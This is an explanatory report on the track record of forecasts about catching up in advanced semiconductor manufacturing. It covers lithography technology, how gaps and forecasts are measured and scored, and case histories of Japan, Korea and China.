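# The track record of forecasts about catching up in advanced semiconductor manufacturing

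## What catching up means and how a forecast of it can be checked

Catching up in semiconductor manufacturing means learning to make chips, or the machines that print them, as well as the world's leaders do. Governments, companies and analysts have predicted since the 1970s when this would happen, first for Japan, then for Korea and Taiwan, and now for China. These forecasts matter for industrial subsidies and export controls, and lately for AI policy, because the most capable AI systems run on the most advanced chips. Many of the forecasts are hard to check because phrases like "ten years behind" and "close to a breakthrough" can each mean several things, and whether a forecast came true often depends on which meaning is used.

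### How a chip is made

A chip is a small piece of silicon that can carry billions of transistors, the switches that process or store information. Some companies, such as Nvidia, only design chips and hire another company, called a foundry, to make them. The factory, or "fab", builds many chips side by side on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, one layer at a time.

Lithography gives each layer its pattern. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes the machine as essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask that holds the pattern, and the optics shrink the image and focus it onto the wafer's light-sensitive surface. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Other machines etch the pattern into the material, deposit new material and measure the result, and the cycle repeats for the next layer.

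Smaller features let a maker fit more transistors into the same area and reduce the energy each operation takes. For decades the industry named its chip generations after feature size, so the smallest feature on a 130 nm chip was 130 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026), the names stopped matching feature size once makers began to raise density by other means, such as building transistors upwards. Marketers kept lowering the number, so "7 nm" and "2 nm" are now labels for process generations, or nodes, and don't match any physical distance.

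Whether a process makes money also depends on yield and throughput. Yield is the share of the chips on a wafer that work. A fab that finishes 1,000 wafers a day, with 500 chips on each, has 450,000 chips to sell at a yield of 90% and 150,000 at a yield of 30%, but its costs are nearly the same. Throughput is the number of wafers a machine processes per hour. ASML's current flagship immersion machines process 330, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

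Lithography can hold back a whole industry because every wafer has to pass through it many times and very few companies can build the machines. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* lists only three: ASML of the Netherlands, and Canon and Nikon of Japan. Even an excellent etching machine is of little use at the leading edge (the most advanced process in mass production) without a lithography machine that can print the pattern to be etched. Tom's Hardware reports that domestic firms supplied more than 40% of the etching and deposition equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, but only 18% of the lithography equipment, most of that for older chips and packaging.

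### From DUV to EUV

The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure follows from the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML writes as

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the feature size, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ depends on the manufacturing process and cannot go below 0.25. To print smaller features, toolmakers can shorten the wavelength or raise the aperture, while chipmakers can lower k₁ towards 0.25.

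The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm. A "dry" machine has air between the lens and the wafer, which keeps the numerical aperture below 1 and the smallest feature above 48 nm. Immersion DUV replaces that air with water, which raises the aperture to 1.35 in the best machines, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. At that aperture, the formula gives a smallest feature of about 36 nm.

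Chipmakers get below that limit by multipatterning, which splits one layer's pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in successive passes. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, began commercial 7 nm production this way in 2018. The extra passes slow production. A machine that can expose 330 wafers an hour finishes only about 80 if the layer needs four exposures. The passes must also line up to within a few nanometres, and every extra step adds a risk of spoiling the wafer. So a fab without newer machines can often still make a more advanced chip, but it will produce fewer good chips per machine per day.

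Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography cuts the wavelength to 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of the DUV wavelength. The light is very hard to produce. ASML's *Light and lasers* describes how one laser pulse flattens a falling droplet of tin and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that emits EUV light, 50,000 times a second. Air absorbs this light, so its whole path has to be in a vacuum. The newest machines have an aperture of only 0.55 but still resolve 8 nm, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. Fabs use EUV for the most intricate layers and DUV for the rest. Each EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on a network of 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

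### The leaders and China in late 2026

ASML is the only seller of EUV machines and held 98.7% of the immersion DUV market in 2024. The leading edge in chips is the generation sold as 2 nm. Intel and Samsung released their first 2 nm products in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC, which made about 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024, earned its first 2 nm revenue in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). SMIC, China's largest foundry, sells chips made with N+3, its third 7 nm process, using imported ASML immersion machines. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* measured the process and found it well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. China's own immersion machines have only just appeared. Their maker, the state-owned Shanghai company Aishengna,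 planned about five for 2026, while ASML delivers roughly 130 in a typical year.

### What "can make it" may mean

A statement that a country "can make" a chip or a machine may refer to any of six milestones.

| Milestone | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | One component or principle works, such as a light source of the right wavelength |
| Prototype machine | A machine runs as a system, perhaps without having printed a wafer |
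| First working chip | A few chips function, made under controlled conditions |
| Commercial product | Customers can buy the machine, or a device with the chip inside |
| High-volume manufacturing | Production is steady, at acceptable yield and throughput |
| Production without foreign machines | The fab's equipment comes from domestic suppliers |

These stages can be many years apart. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source, which Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put at three to five years from mass production. ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts. The Langdao Silex source is a laboratory demonstration, and experts cited by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. A separate project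 in Shenzhen has been one stage further along since early 2025, with a prototype that generates EUV light but had not exposed a wafer as of August 2026. ASML shipped its first sample EUV machines in 2006, and TSMC and Samsung put the technology into production in 2019. A forecast that "EUV will arrive in 2006" was therefore right if "arrive" meant the first sample machines, but thirteen years too early if it meant use in production.

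The step to high-volume manufacturing is the easiest to overlook, because the machines visibly exist by then. When news of the Aishengna machines came out in July 2026, analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that having a handful of tools is different from having tools fit for volume production. They wrote in a note quoted in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) that volume production depends on yield, throughput, reliability over thousands of wafer runs, and overlay, which is how accurately each printed layer lines up with the last.

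Production without foreign machines does not really belong at the top of the ladder, where forecasts often put it, because a country can reach it for old nodes while still importing everything for new ones. SMIC, by contrast, has a commercial product at 7 nm but depends almost completely on ASML. Independence is also a matter of degree. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components of the new Chinese immersion machines come from Japan, and that slow deliveries of those components have limited output in 2026.

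### Measuring the gap

Analysts usually state a gap in years, generations or market share. The gap in years is the time since the leader first did what the follower does now. The gap in generations is the number of nodes between their best processes. Market share compares sales, regardless of the type of chip. These measures can easily give different results. Suppose, hypothetically, that the leader introduces process A in 2010, B in 2012, C in 2014 and, after a delay, D in 2018, while the follower starts A in 2014 and C in 2019. Between 2014 and 2019, the gap grows from four years to five but shrinks from two generations to one.

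| | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's best process | C | D |
| Follower's best process | A | C |
| Gap in generations | 2 | 1 |
| Gap in years | 4 | 5 |
| Follower's market share | 10% | 7% |

The follower has halved its gap in generations, yet it is a year further behind, because the leader has slowed down and each generation now represents more time. Its share has also fallen, which could happen if buyers mostly want D. An analyst could accurately report that this follower is gaining or losing ground, depending on the measure.

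In 2026, SMIC closed most of its gap with Samsung in foundry revenue without catching up in technology. Samsung had 7.2% of foundry revenue in 2025 and SMIC had 5.32%, according to Focus Taiwan. By the second quarter of 2026, TrendForce put their shares at 5.9% and 5.4%. In those same months, Samsung started selling 2 nm-class chips while SMIC stayed at 7 nm. SMIC's growth came largely from chips for PCs and notebooks and from supporting chips for AI servers, so it is little evidence of progress at the leading edge. Whether SMIC is catching up in revenue also depends on which company it is compared with. TSMC's share rose from 70.4% in the last quarter of 2025 to 72.5%, so SMIC fell further behind TSMC even as it gained on Samsung.

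Physical measurements avoid the trouble with node labels, but people can still select the measurements that suit their case. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found that the tightest wiring on SMIC's newest process repeats every 32.5 nm, against 36 nm on Intel's 18A, a 2 nm-class process. They rightly call that comparison cherry-picked. SMIC's process trails 18A by 38% on transistor density, as James (2026) reported from the same teardown in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*.

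A gap in years also describes the follower's current position without forecasting when it will catch up. ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. A follower that knows which approaches failed might reach the leader's current position in half that time, while one that cannot buy the parts might need twice as long. In either case, the leader will have moved further ahead by then.

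### Kinds of forecast and how to score them

The simplest forecast is a point date. For example, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. The score is the number of years between the forecast date and the actual one, recorded as early or late, because forecasters who are all too early have a different problem from those whose errors scatter both ways. If the date passes and the event still hasn't happened, the error is at least the time elapsed since that date.

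Official targets look like point dates but call for more caution. Beijing wants its EUV prototype to produce chips by 2028, but people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Officials also set targets to mobilise money and staff, so they may not have expected to meet a target they missed. If a target includes a quantity, partial success counts. Aishengna's plan for 2027 is about 20 machines, so building 12 would meet about 60% of it.

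Extrapolation extends a past trend, and one can check it each year before the forecast period ends. The best-known trend in the industry is Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of a transistor. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review shows that actual costs followed the predicted curve fairly well from 2004 to 2012 and then levelled off. A forecast that extended the curve in 2011 would have been wrong almost immediately, despite seven years of supporting evidence.

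A base-rate forecast starts from how long comparable efforts took. The AI Futures Project counts 23 years from the founding of an American EUV research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's first 5 nm production with EUV in 2020. It adds those 23 years to two possible starting points for China's effort, 2015 and 2021, and gets 2038 to 2044 for EUV production at commercial scale. A second method matches China's 2025 prototype with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 and gives 2037 to 2039. Scoring such a range means checking both whether the event fell inside it and how wide it was, since a fifty-year range would rarely miss. The weakness here is that the reference class, the set of past cases behind the base rate, contains only one company for EUV.

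Probabilities allow the most exact scoring. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance that a Chinese fab will reach some milestone by a set date, another gives 20%, and the fab misses it. The first scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and the second (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If the fab had reached the milestone, they would have scored 0.09 and 0.64. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which is a useful benchmark.

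The rule also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction worsens the score on average. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, though, because events with a true chance of 70% fail to happen three times in ten. Ten questions about Chinese chips are not ten independent tests either, since one change in export rules can settle most of them. A forecast such as "likely within the decade" can't be given a Brier score until someone assigns a probability to "likely".

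### Traps in reading the record

Vague wording is the most common problem and the easiest to avoid. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, asked seven experts when China would develop an internationally competitive lithography industry, without specifying a machine, node or quantity. A question on the crowd-forecasting platform Metaculus used a "fully functional" EUV machine as its criterion, and the AI Futures Project objects that a single prototype might satisfy it many years before high-volume manufacturing. News reports have the same weakness. The Reuters story in The Straits Times said the Aishengna machines were in mass production, at about five a year. A checkable forecast specifies the milestone, the node, the quantity, the date and whose evidence will decide whether it came true.

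The record can also be distorted by which forecasts people remember. If a hundred forecasts say that some country will not reach a given node within five years, and ninety come true, people rarely quote the ninety because nothing happened. They quote the other ten for decades, so a reader who collects famous quotations will conclude that sceptics are always wrong. People also forget announced breakthroughs that come to nothing, which makes optimists look more accurate than they were. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China caused a stir a few years ago with a claimed DUV machine and that he has yet to hear of it in mass production. The remedy is to choose a defined source, such as one survey or one series of annual plans, before looking at the results, and to include every forecast in it.

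The hardest problem to correct for is that a forecast can provoke a policy that makes it wrong. If officials in Washington hear that China will soon make leading-edge chips, they may restrict the machines it needs, and the prediction then fails partly because they believed it. American pressure stopped the first delivery of an EUV machine to SMIC in 2019, Nikkei Asia reports. A forecaster who had counted on that delivery might have judged SMIC's engineers correctly and still missed the date by years. Restrictions can also make a pessimistic forecast wrong. Chinese chipmakers long had little reason to buy inferior domestic equipment, so it was sensible to predict that local toolmakers would stay small until the controls gave them captive customers. The combined revenue of the five largest toolmakers has grown by 473% since 2019.

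Forecasters can protect themselves by stating a condition, such as export rules staying as they are. If the rules change, the forecast should count as neither a hit nor a miss. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban the servicing of ASML immersion machines already installed at SMIC and four other Chinese companies. A forecast of SMIC's output in 2028 that ignores this possibility combines a judgement about engineering with an unstated assumption about Congress, so the actual output will not show whether the engineering judgement was right.

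## Japan's rise in memory chips and lithography, 1976 to 1995

American forecasters misjudged Japan's chip industry twice, in opposite directions. In 1979 a federal agency expected the United States to stay ahead for the foreseeable future, but Japanese firms took most of the memory market within a few years and led the world in chip sales by 1986. In 1987 a Pentagon panel warned of further American decline, but American firms had regained the lead by 1995. The second forecast is harder to score because the US government acted on it, which may have changed the outcome.

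### American expectations in 1978 and 1979

The contest was mainly over dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard memory chip in computers. A new generation arrived about every two and a half years with four times as many bits per chip, so makers went from 4K chips (about 4,000 bits) to 16K, 64K and 256K. Competing chips within a generation were much alike, so buyers chose largely on price and reliability.

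In October 1978 Wilfred Corrigan, chairman of the chipmaker Fairchild, told a Senate hearing that American firms supplied more than 60% of the world's semiconductors and were winning. He was less confident about the future, according to his testimony in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Industrial Technology* (1978). Japan's government was directing large research programmes, the American chip trade with Japan had just gone into deficit, and a new plant cost $15 million to $20 million, up from as little as $2 million ten years earlier. Corrigan wanted tax relief, action against underpriced imports and research subsidies. George Heilmeier of Texas Instruments told the same hearing that government should do less.

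The closest thing to an official forecast was the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Competitive Factors Influencing World Trade in Integrated Circuits* (1979). In it, officials expected American industry to remain the main producer and technological leader for the foreseeable future, while losing some market share to Japan. They expected this despite evidence suggesting that Japanese firms needed less capital and labour for the same output, and that Japan's joint research was likely to narrow the technology gap sharply.

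American executives emphatically denied to the commission that Japanese chips were more reliable than theirs, and cited independent laboratory tests. But in 1979 the computer maker Hewlett-Packard, a large buyer of chips, published a study that found Japanese chips had one twenty-seventh the defect rate of American ones, according to *In the Chips*, a history of the contest published by the Los Angeles Times in March 1995.

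### How Japanese firms took the memory market

A paper by the political scientist Jeffrey Hart in *The Origins of the U.S.-Japanese Semiconductor Dispute* (Hart, 1987) and the Pentagon panel's own report (Defense Science Board, 1987) tracked the change. Their open-market figures exclude "captive" production, meaning chips that companies such as IBM made for their own equipment.

| Year | American share of open-market chip sales | Japanese share of open-market chip sales | Japanese share in a DRAM generation |
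|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | nearly 60% | 20% | close to zero |
| 1978 | 60% | 24% | – |
| 1979 | – | – | 43% of 16K chips sold in the US |
| 1981 | – | – | almost 70% of 64K chips on the open US market |
| 1985 | under 50% | 40% | – |
| 1986 | 43% | 46% | over 90% of 256K chips |

The American decline was gradual in total chip sales, so anyone who followed only that figure would have missed the collapse in memory, which was already visible by 1981. Memory changed faster because companies competed anew with each generation of chips, and the Defense Science Board judged that a six-month delay could be decisive. By 1986 seven of the nine American DRAM makers had left the business.

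The trade commission's forecast was therefore right about the direction of market share but wrong about who would lead, at least on the open market. Even in hindsight, the date when Japan overtook the United States depends on whose count one uses. With captive production included, the Defense Science Board still had American firms ahead in 1986, by 50% to 39%. Hart reproduces an estimate by the research firm Dataquest, also supposed to include captive production, that puts Japan ahead that year, with $15.0 billion against $11.7 billion.

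Japan's advance started in March 1976, when the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, the telecommunications ministry and the main chipmakers, including NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu, began a four-year research programme in very large-scale integration (VLSI), meaning chips with 100,000 or more components. An earlier project had failed because its planners did not anticipate American advances in computers. This time, Hart explains, the partners concentrated on manufacturing processes and chip design. They spent much of the money on American production and testing machines, worked out how they were built, and developed improved versions that Japanese suppliers could make. All the firms could use the results, which saved each of them millions of dollars in research. They then competed fiercely on products.

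The U.S. International Trade Commission put the project's funding at $360 million over four years. The Japanese firms' own spending on factories was at least as important. It rose from $116 million in 1977 to $420 million in 1979, so the firms had chips to sell when American demand for memory jumped in 1978. American makers could not meet that demand because they had invested too little after the recession of 1974–75.

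Japanese chipmakers could spend heavily because capital was cheap and their owners were patient. From 1970 to 1985 they put about 35% of their sales into plant and equipment, compared with 20% at American firms. Chips sold on the open market brought in less than a fifth of NEC's revenue, so its other businesses could cover its losses in a bad year for chips, while National Semiconductor in California depended on chips for more than 80%. The Defense Science Board noted that much of Japanese industry had earned only 1% to 3% on its assets in the 1970s, and doubted that any American firm could survive for long on that. But lack of access to money was not the main American problem, since many American chipmakers used their cash to pay off long-term debt in the good years of 1983 and 1984.

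Higher yields gave the Japanese firms lower costs and a better reputation. The Japanese firms had also automated assembly at home, while American firms moved that work to Southeast Asia, where labour was cheap. Some observers thought automation had taught them how to improve the whole production process, though Hart points out that the American firms that stayed competitive also had offshore plants.

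These advantages determined which firms stayed in the market through the slump of 1985. Firms in both countries had built too many factories, and by one estimate, world demand late that year was about 40% of capacity. The price of a 256K DRAM fell from $38 in January 1984 to $2.10 two years later. Japanese firms lost billions of dollars, often selling below cost, but they stayed in the market while most American firms left.

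Japanese companies also took the lead in lithography, where Nikon and Canon displaced GCA and Perkin-Elmer, the two American companies that had dominated the world market, according to *The Tunnel at the End of the Light* in Issues in Science and Technology. The American share of the whole chipmaking equipment market fell from more than 90% in the early 1970s to less than 50% in 1986, a steeper fall than in chips. The VLSI project had produced large advances in lithography, and Japanese chipmakers also treated their suppliers differently. Jim Morgan, head of the American equipment maker Applied Materials, told the Los Angeles Times that Japanese customers helped his company find the faults in its machines, while American customers pushed down its prices and blamed it when something went wrong.

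### The Defense Science Board's forecast

The Pentagon commissioned its study in December 1985, near the bottom of the slump. Norman Augustine, president of the defence contractor Martin Marietta, chaired the panel. Its members included Jack Kilby, an inventor of the integrated circuit, and Erich Bloch, a former IBM vice president who ran the National Science Foundation. Senior people from Intel, Motorola, IBM, AT&T and Texas Instruments advised it. The panel heard more than 50 presentations in about ten months and reached unanimous conclusions.

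The advisers were about as well informed as anyone, but several worked for companies that stood to gain from the remedy. The adviser from Texas Instruments, George Heilmeier, had asked the government in 1978 to do less.

The panel argued that American forces relied on superior electronics to offset the Soviet Union's larger numbers, and that superior electronics required the best chips. It believed that only high-volume commercial production could keep a country at the forefront of chip technology, because it funded research and because much of the critical technology lay in the manufacturing process itself. DRAM led advances in manufacturing, and many other chips built on its technology, so the panel thought their production was very likely to follow DRAM abroad, along with the makers of materials and equipment. It thought the computer and telecommunications industries could then follow.

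It also compared the two countries technology by technology.

| Technology | Position in 1987, according to the panel |
|---|---|
| Most silicon chips, including memory | Japan ahead and pulling away |
| Microprocessors and custom logic | US ahead, lead shrinking |
| Optical and fast digital chips in materials other than silicon | Japan ahead |
| Linear chips in those materials, for radar and satellites | US ahead, thanks to military demand |
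| Most processing equipment | About level, with Japan pulling ahead in key areas |
| Software | US still prominent |

Much of this came from a government working group's study, which the panel itself called "highly subjective". Other evidence gave it some support. The National Research Council had found Japan ahead in seven of ten key microelectronics technologies, and in 1985 Japanese researchers had more papers than Americans at the leading conference on solid-state circuits for the first time.

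The panel expected that, if the trends continued, American forces would depend on foreign technology for critical capabilities within a decade, and weapons designers in the 1990s would have to choose between foreign chips and second-best American ones. It also thought that American chipmakers might "very soon" be competitive only in small specialty markets, and that Japan's dominance in chips would be a step towards dominating the world information market. It gave no probabilities, and only the first two predictions have dates precise enough to check.

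Many industry experts had believed that American weapons were already full of foreign chips, but the panel found much less dependence. In one survey of ten Air Force space systems, only about 3% of the chip types were foreign. The panel attributed this to a delay, since engineers had designed those systems when American firms still dominated. This explanation is plausible, but it meant that the strongest direct evidence on military dependence could not count against the forecast for some years.

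The panel's main proposal was a manufacturing institute that American chipmakers would own jointly. They would put in about $250 million, and the Pentagon would add $200 million a year for five years. The institute would develop the process for a 64-megabit DRAM, with 64 times the capacity of the best chip then on sale. The panel also wanted eight university research centres and more military spending on chip research. Its members disagreed about whether to add a "Buy American" rule.

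The Reagan administration at first opposed the institute as improper industrial policy. Congress approved it anyway, and it became the consortium SEMATECH. Industry and the Pentagon each agreed to contribute $100 million a year, which made the Pentagon's share half what the panel had asked for.

Readers at the time understood that the forecast was conditional. *Our Endangered Industrial Base*, an October 1987 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, repeated the warning about dependence within a decade but said the institute might moderate or even correct the drift.

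### The American recovery

From 1978 to 1986, Japan's share of open-market sales rose by about 2.75 percentage points a year, while the American share fell by about 2.1. If those rates had continued, Japan would have had about 71% of the market in 1995 and the United States about 24%. Instead, by March 1995 American firms had regained the lead in sales, and Intel was by far the world's largest chipmaker. The US National Academies put American sales in 2000 at $102 billion, half the world total.

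The panel's fear that American firms would survive only in specialty markets did not come true. Its prediction about military dependence is much harder to check, because most weapons programmes' only record of where their chips came from was the label on the finished part.

The panel was largely right about lithography. GCA and Perkin-Elmer never recovered, and the United States eventually had no maker of lithography machines. ASML took the lead from Nikon and Canon in 2002. By then the US government had kept Nikon out of the research partnership on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

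The largest single cause of the chip market's reversal was probably a shift in demand from consumer electronics, where Japanese firms were strongest, to personal computers and communications. Microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, now sold in large enough numbers to keep their makers at the leading edge of manufacturing, a role the panel had attributed to DRAM. The panel had recognized the American lead in microprocessors but expected it to shrink.

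Japanese executives attributed this to luck, because the standard personal computer happened to use Intel's chips. One of them, Susumu Kohyama of Toshiba, predicted in 1995 that Japan would remain equal in strength to the United States. By 2000 that forecast had failed in terms of sales, since American firms had half the world total and Japanese firms shared the rest with those of Korea, Taiwan and Europe.

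Japan's financial slump came at the same time. In the late 1980s companies could borrow almost for free against land at inflated prices, and even steelmakers started making chips. In 1989 Japan was still investing twice as much as the United States in new capacity. Then land and share prices fell, interest rates rose, and by 1992 chip investment had dropped by 40%. The panel had described cheap Japanese capital as a deep-rooted feature of the economy, but a large part of that advantage disappeared within five years of the report. South Korean competition, which Japanese firms had dismissed, made things worse for them in memory chips.

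The 1986 trade agreement is the policy with the clearest measurable effects. Under American pressure, Japan agreed to stop its firms from selling chips below cost and accepted goals for foreign sales in its home market. The price of a 256K DRAM rose from $2.30 in July 1986 to an estimated $5.00 by October. In April 1987 the United States imposed tariffs because it thought Japan was breaking the agreement. The foreign share of the Japanese chip market rose from 8% in 1986 to 23% in 1994.

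It is less clear that the agreement saved the American industry. Most American DRAM makers had already quit, so Japanese firms got much of the benefit of higher DRAM prices, which also helped Korean makers enter the market. The better argument that it did concerns EPROMs, another kind of memory chip, which Intel still sold after it left DRAM. Intel officials told the Los Angeles Times that without protection for EPROMs the company could not have paid to develop its microprocessors.

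If that is true, the agreement helped create the product that made DRAM less important. But Intel was not a neutral source. Its chief executive, Andrew Grove, had lobbied hard for government help, and had sent one reluctant official a pawnshop fiddle to suggest that the official was fiddling while the industry burned. IBM had also invested $250 million in Intel, so the trade agreement was not the company's only support.

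SEMATECH's effect is harder to isolate. The National Academies regard better manufacturing as central to the recovery, and an Intel process engineer said in 1995 that the company's defect levels were less than a tenth of what they had been a decade earlier. SEMATECH helped chipmakers and toolmakers plan together, and when American firms expanded in 1993, they could buy good American equipment that SEMATECH had partly financed. But firms had started working on quality before SEMATECH existed, and there is no comparison group of similar American chipmakers without it.

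SEMATECH failed to save the American lithography industry. GCA and Perkin-Elmer used money from SEMATECH and the Pentagon to build machines that could compete with Nikon's and Canon's, but the leading American chipmakers mostly declined to buy them. The chipmakers doubted that the American firms could produce and service enough machines, and they already had early access to new models through their relationships with Nikon and Canon. Silicon Valley Group took over Perkin-Elmer's lithography business in 1990, struggled to find customers, and was bought by ASML in 2001. A forecaster who took the competitive American machines of the early 1990s as proof of a comeback would have been wrong, because customers also had to trust the manufacturers to deliver in volume.

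### Was the forecast wrong or averted?

The panel's main predictions assumed that the trends would continue. They did not, so strictly the predictions were neither right nor wrong. The panel's reasoning can still be tested, especially its most important claim, that other chips would follow DRAM abroad. American firms regained the overall lead without winning back the DRAM market, so DRAM was less decisive than the panel believed.

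The timing also suggests that policy was not the main cause. In 1989, three years after the trade agreement and two after the panel's report, many people still thought the American response was hopelessly late. The turn came after 1990, with the slump in Japan and the growth of the personal computer, neither of which the US government controlled. However, George Scalise of National Semiconductor said that most of the big American firms would have gone out of business without the dumping cases. He too had an interest in saying so, but several of these firms were in danger in 1985 and 1986, and they had to survive to benefit from the personal computer. Policy most likely helped some firms stay in business until the market turned in their favour. To that extent it averted the predicted outcome, but the forecast would probably have been too pessimistic about the industry as a whole even without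 the policy.

The panel's data on 1987 were mostly sound, but it wrongly assumed that the conditions behind Japan's success, especially the central place of DRAM and the low cost of capital, would last. It had evidence that such conditions could change quickly. The panel itself noted that a few months of currency movements had largely removed the exchange rate problem that had hurt American exporters for years.

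### The free-market objection

Some people at the time rejected the case for intervention. In January 1988 the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, published Eugene Volokh's *The Semiconductor Industry and Foreign Competition*. The paper accepted the market figures and called the American performance in memory chips disastrous, but disputed that this justified protection. It argued that before restricting trade, the country should consider the interests of the nation as a whole, which might differ from those of its chipmakers. It also rejected the idea that a trade deficit with Japan showed that Japan was gaining more from the trade.

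The claim about differing interests held up well. IBM and other large companies had already blocked a call for import restrictions in the industry's 1985 trade complaint. According to *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, some chip prices rose so steeply after the agreement that American computer makers forced the government to drop the anti-dumping provisions when it renegotiated the deal in 1991. American buyers had been paying more for memory chips, and much of the extra money went to the Japanese firms that the policy was supposed to restrain.

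The paper's scepticism about government help is less convincing if Intel's account of its EPROM revenue is roughly right, because a strong microprocessor industry benefited far more than the chipmakers. The United States did act, so the recovery doesn't show that it could safely have done nothing. The sceptics' claims about who would pay for the trade agreement were better supported than their claims about what would have happened without it.

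## Korea's rise in memory chips, 1983 to 1994

In February 1983 Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, decided to invest heavily in memory chips. Korean factories then mostly assembled chips for foreign companies. Wafer processing made up only 4.3% of the country's semiconductor production (Kim 1996, *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry*). Within ten years Samsung was the world's largest maker of DRAM. Outside analysts had expected much less. Only one of their forecasts, from the CIA, had a clear time limit, and it was right about Korean technology in general but wrong about DRAM.

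### What outsiders expected

The CIA's *South Korea* (June 1983), a confidential assessment, forecast that Korean technology would stay "well behind" that of developed countries for at least the rest of the 1980s. It expected Korea to find niches within five years in medium-technology products such as small computers and machine tools. On chips, it mostly reported company plans. Samsung planned to start making 32K memory in 1984, Hyundai to spend $450 million over five years, and Goldstar (later LG) to make 64K chips by 1984. The analysts thought Goldstar could probably meet its goal.

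The analysts saw considerable strengths in Korea. A Korean company could hire four or five engineers for the pay of one young American. The big conglomerates could cover losses in a new business with profits from others, and they learned foreign technology quickly. Hyundai had already brought several Korean-American scientists home to oversee research on 64K chips. The analysts also saw weaknesses, including weak marketing, poor quality control and a likely shortage of scientists. They noted that Japanese companies refused to share advanced electronics technology with a future competitor.

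Kilnam Chon, a computer scientist at a Korean research university, worried mainly about design in *State-of-the-Art Series on Microelectronics No. 3* (1984), a paper for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. Companies that bought a complete production process from abroad learned to run it but not to design the next product, so they often had to buy another process for each generation. The universities turned out enough graduates, but experienced design engineers and middle managers were scarce. Chon gave no date for catching up, but the paper included a forecast that components would fall from 45% of Korean electronics output in 1981 to 33% in 1991. Components include picture tubes and circuit boards as well as chips, so this is only indirect evidence, but it does not suggest that anyone foresaw a memory boom.

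The CIA's analysts were still cautious in November 1985. Under the heading "Not Another Japan", *South Korea* (CIA, 1985) listed obstacles that Japan had not faced two decades earlier: a small home market, dependence on foreign technology and capital, protectionism abroad, heavy defence spending and a large foreign debt. Its outlook for 1985 to 1995 warned that a lack of expertise and a strategy of leapfrogging into 64K, 256K and 1-megabit chips would "pose difficult challenges", which is too vague to score. The warning also relied on old information. The analysts thought Korean companies had not yet started making 64K chips, but Samsung had been selling them for over a year.

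The best of these forecasts was in *Korean Semiconductor Industry Analysis* (1986), by the market research firm Dataquest. Dataquest thought the Koreans were trying to build a self-sufficient chip industry in five years, when Japan had taken twenty, and that they could attempt it only with foreign partners. After the 1985 slump they had the expertise, licences and people but no market, and their main weakness was marketing in the United States and Europe. Dataquest still expected them to design, make and sell their own chips in the West during the next business cycle. The memory market recovered in 1987, and Samsung's share of it rose from 1.4% in 1986 to 5.6% in 1988, so the forecast came true at least for Samsung. Korea did not become self-sufficient, since it went on importing most of its chipmaking equipment.

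### The gap, generation by generation

Samsung had a working 64K chip by November 1983. Five months earlier, CIA analysts had written that it was planning 32K chips for 1984. The table covers Samsung's chips from the 64K to the 256M, which holds about 256 million bits. The leader's dates for the first four generations are approximate because they are Samsung's dates minus the reported gaps.

| DRAM generation | Samsung's first working chip | Leader's first working chip | Gap | Samsung's first sales or volume production |
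|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | November 1983 | 1978–79 | 4 to 5 years | September 1984 |
| 256K | October 1984 | late 1982 | 2 years | Customer samples in 1985 |
| 1M | July 1986 | mid-1985 | 1 year | – |
| 4M | 1988 | 1987–88 | 6 months | 1989 |
| 16M | 1989 or 1990 | Japanese firms first | Small | Ahead of Japanese firms |
| 64M | 1992 | Japanese firms first | Small | Ahead of Japanese firms |
| 256M | August 1994 | Disputed | Disputed | Ahead of Japanese firms |

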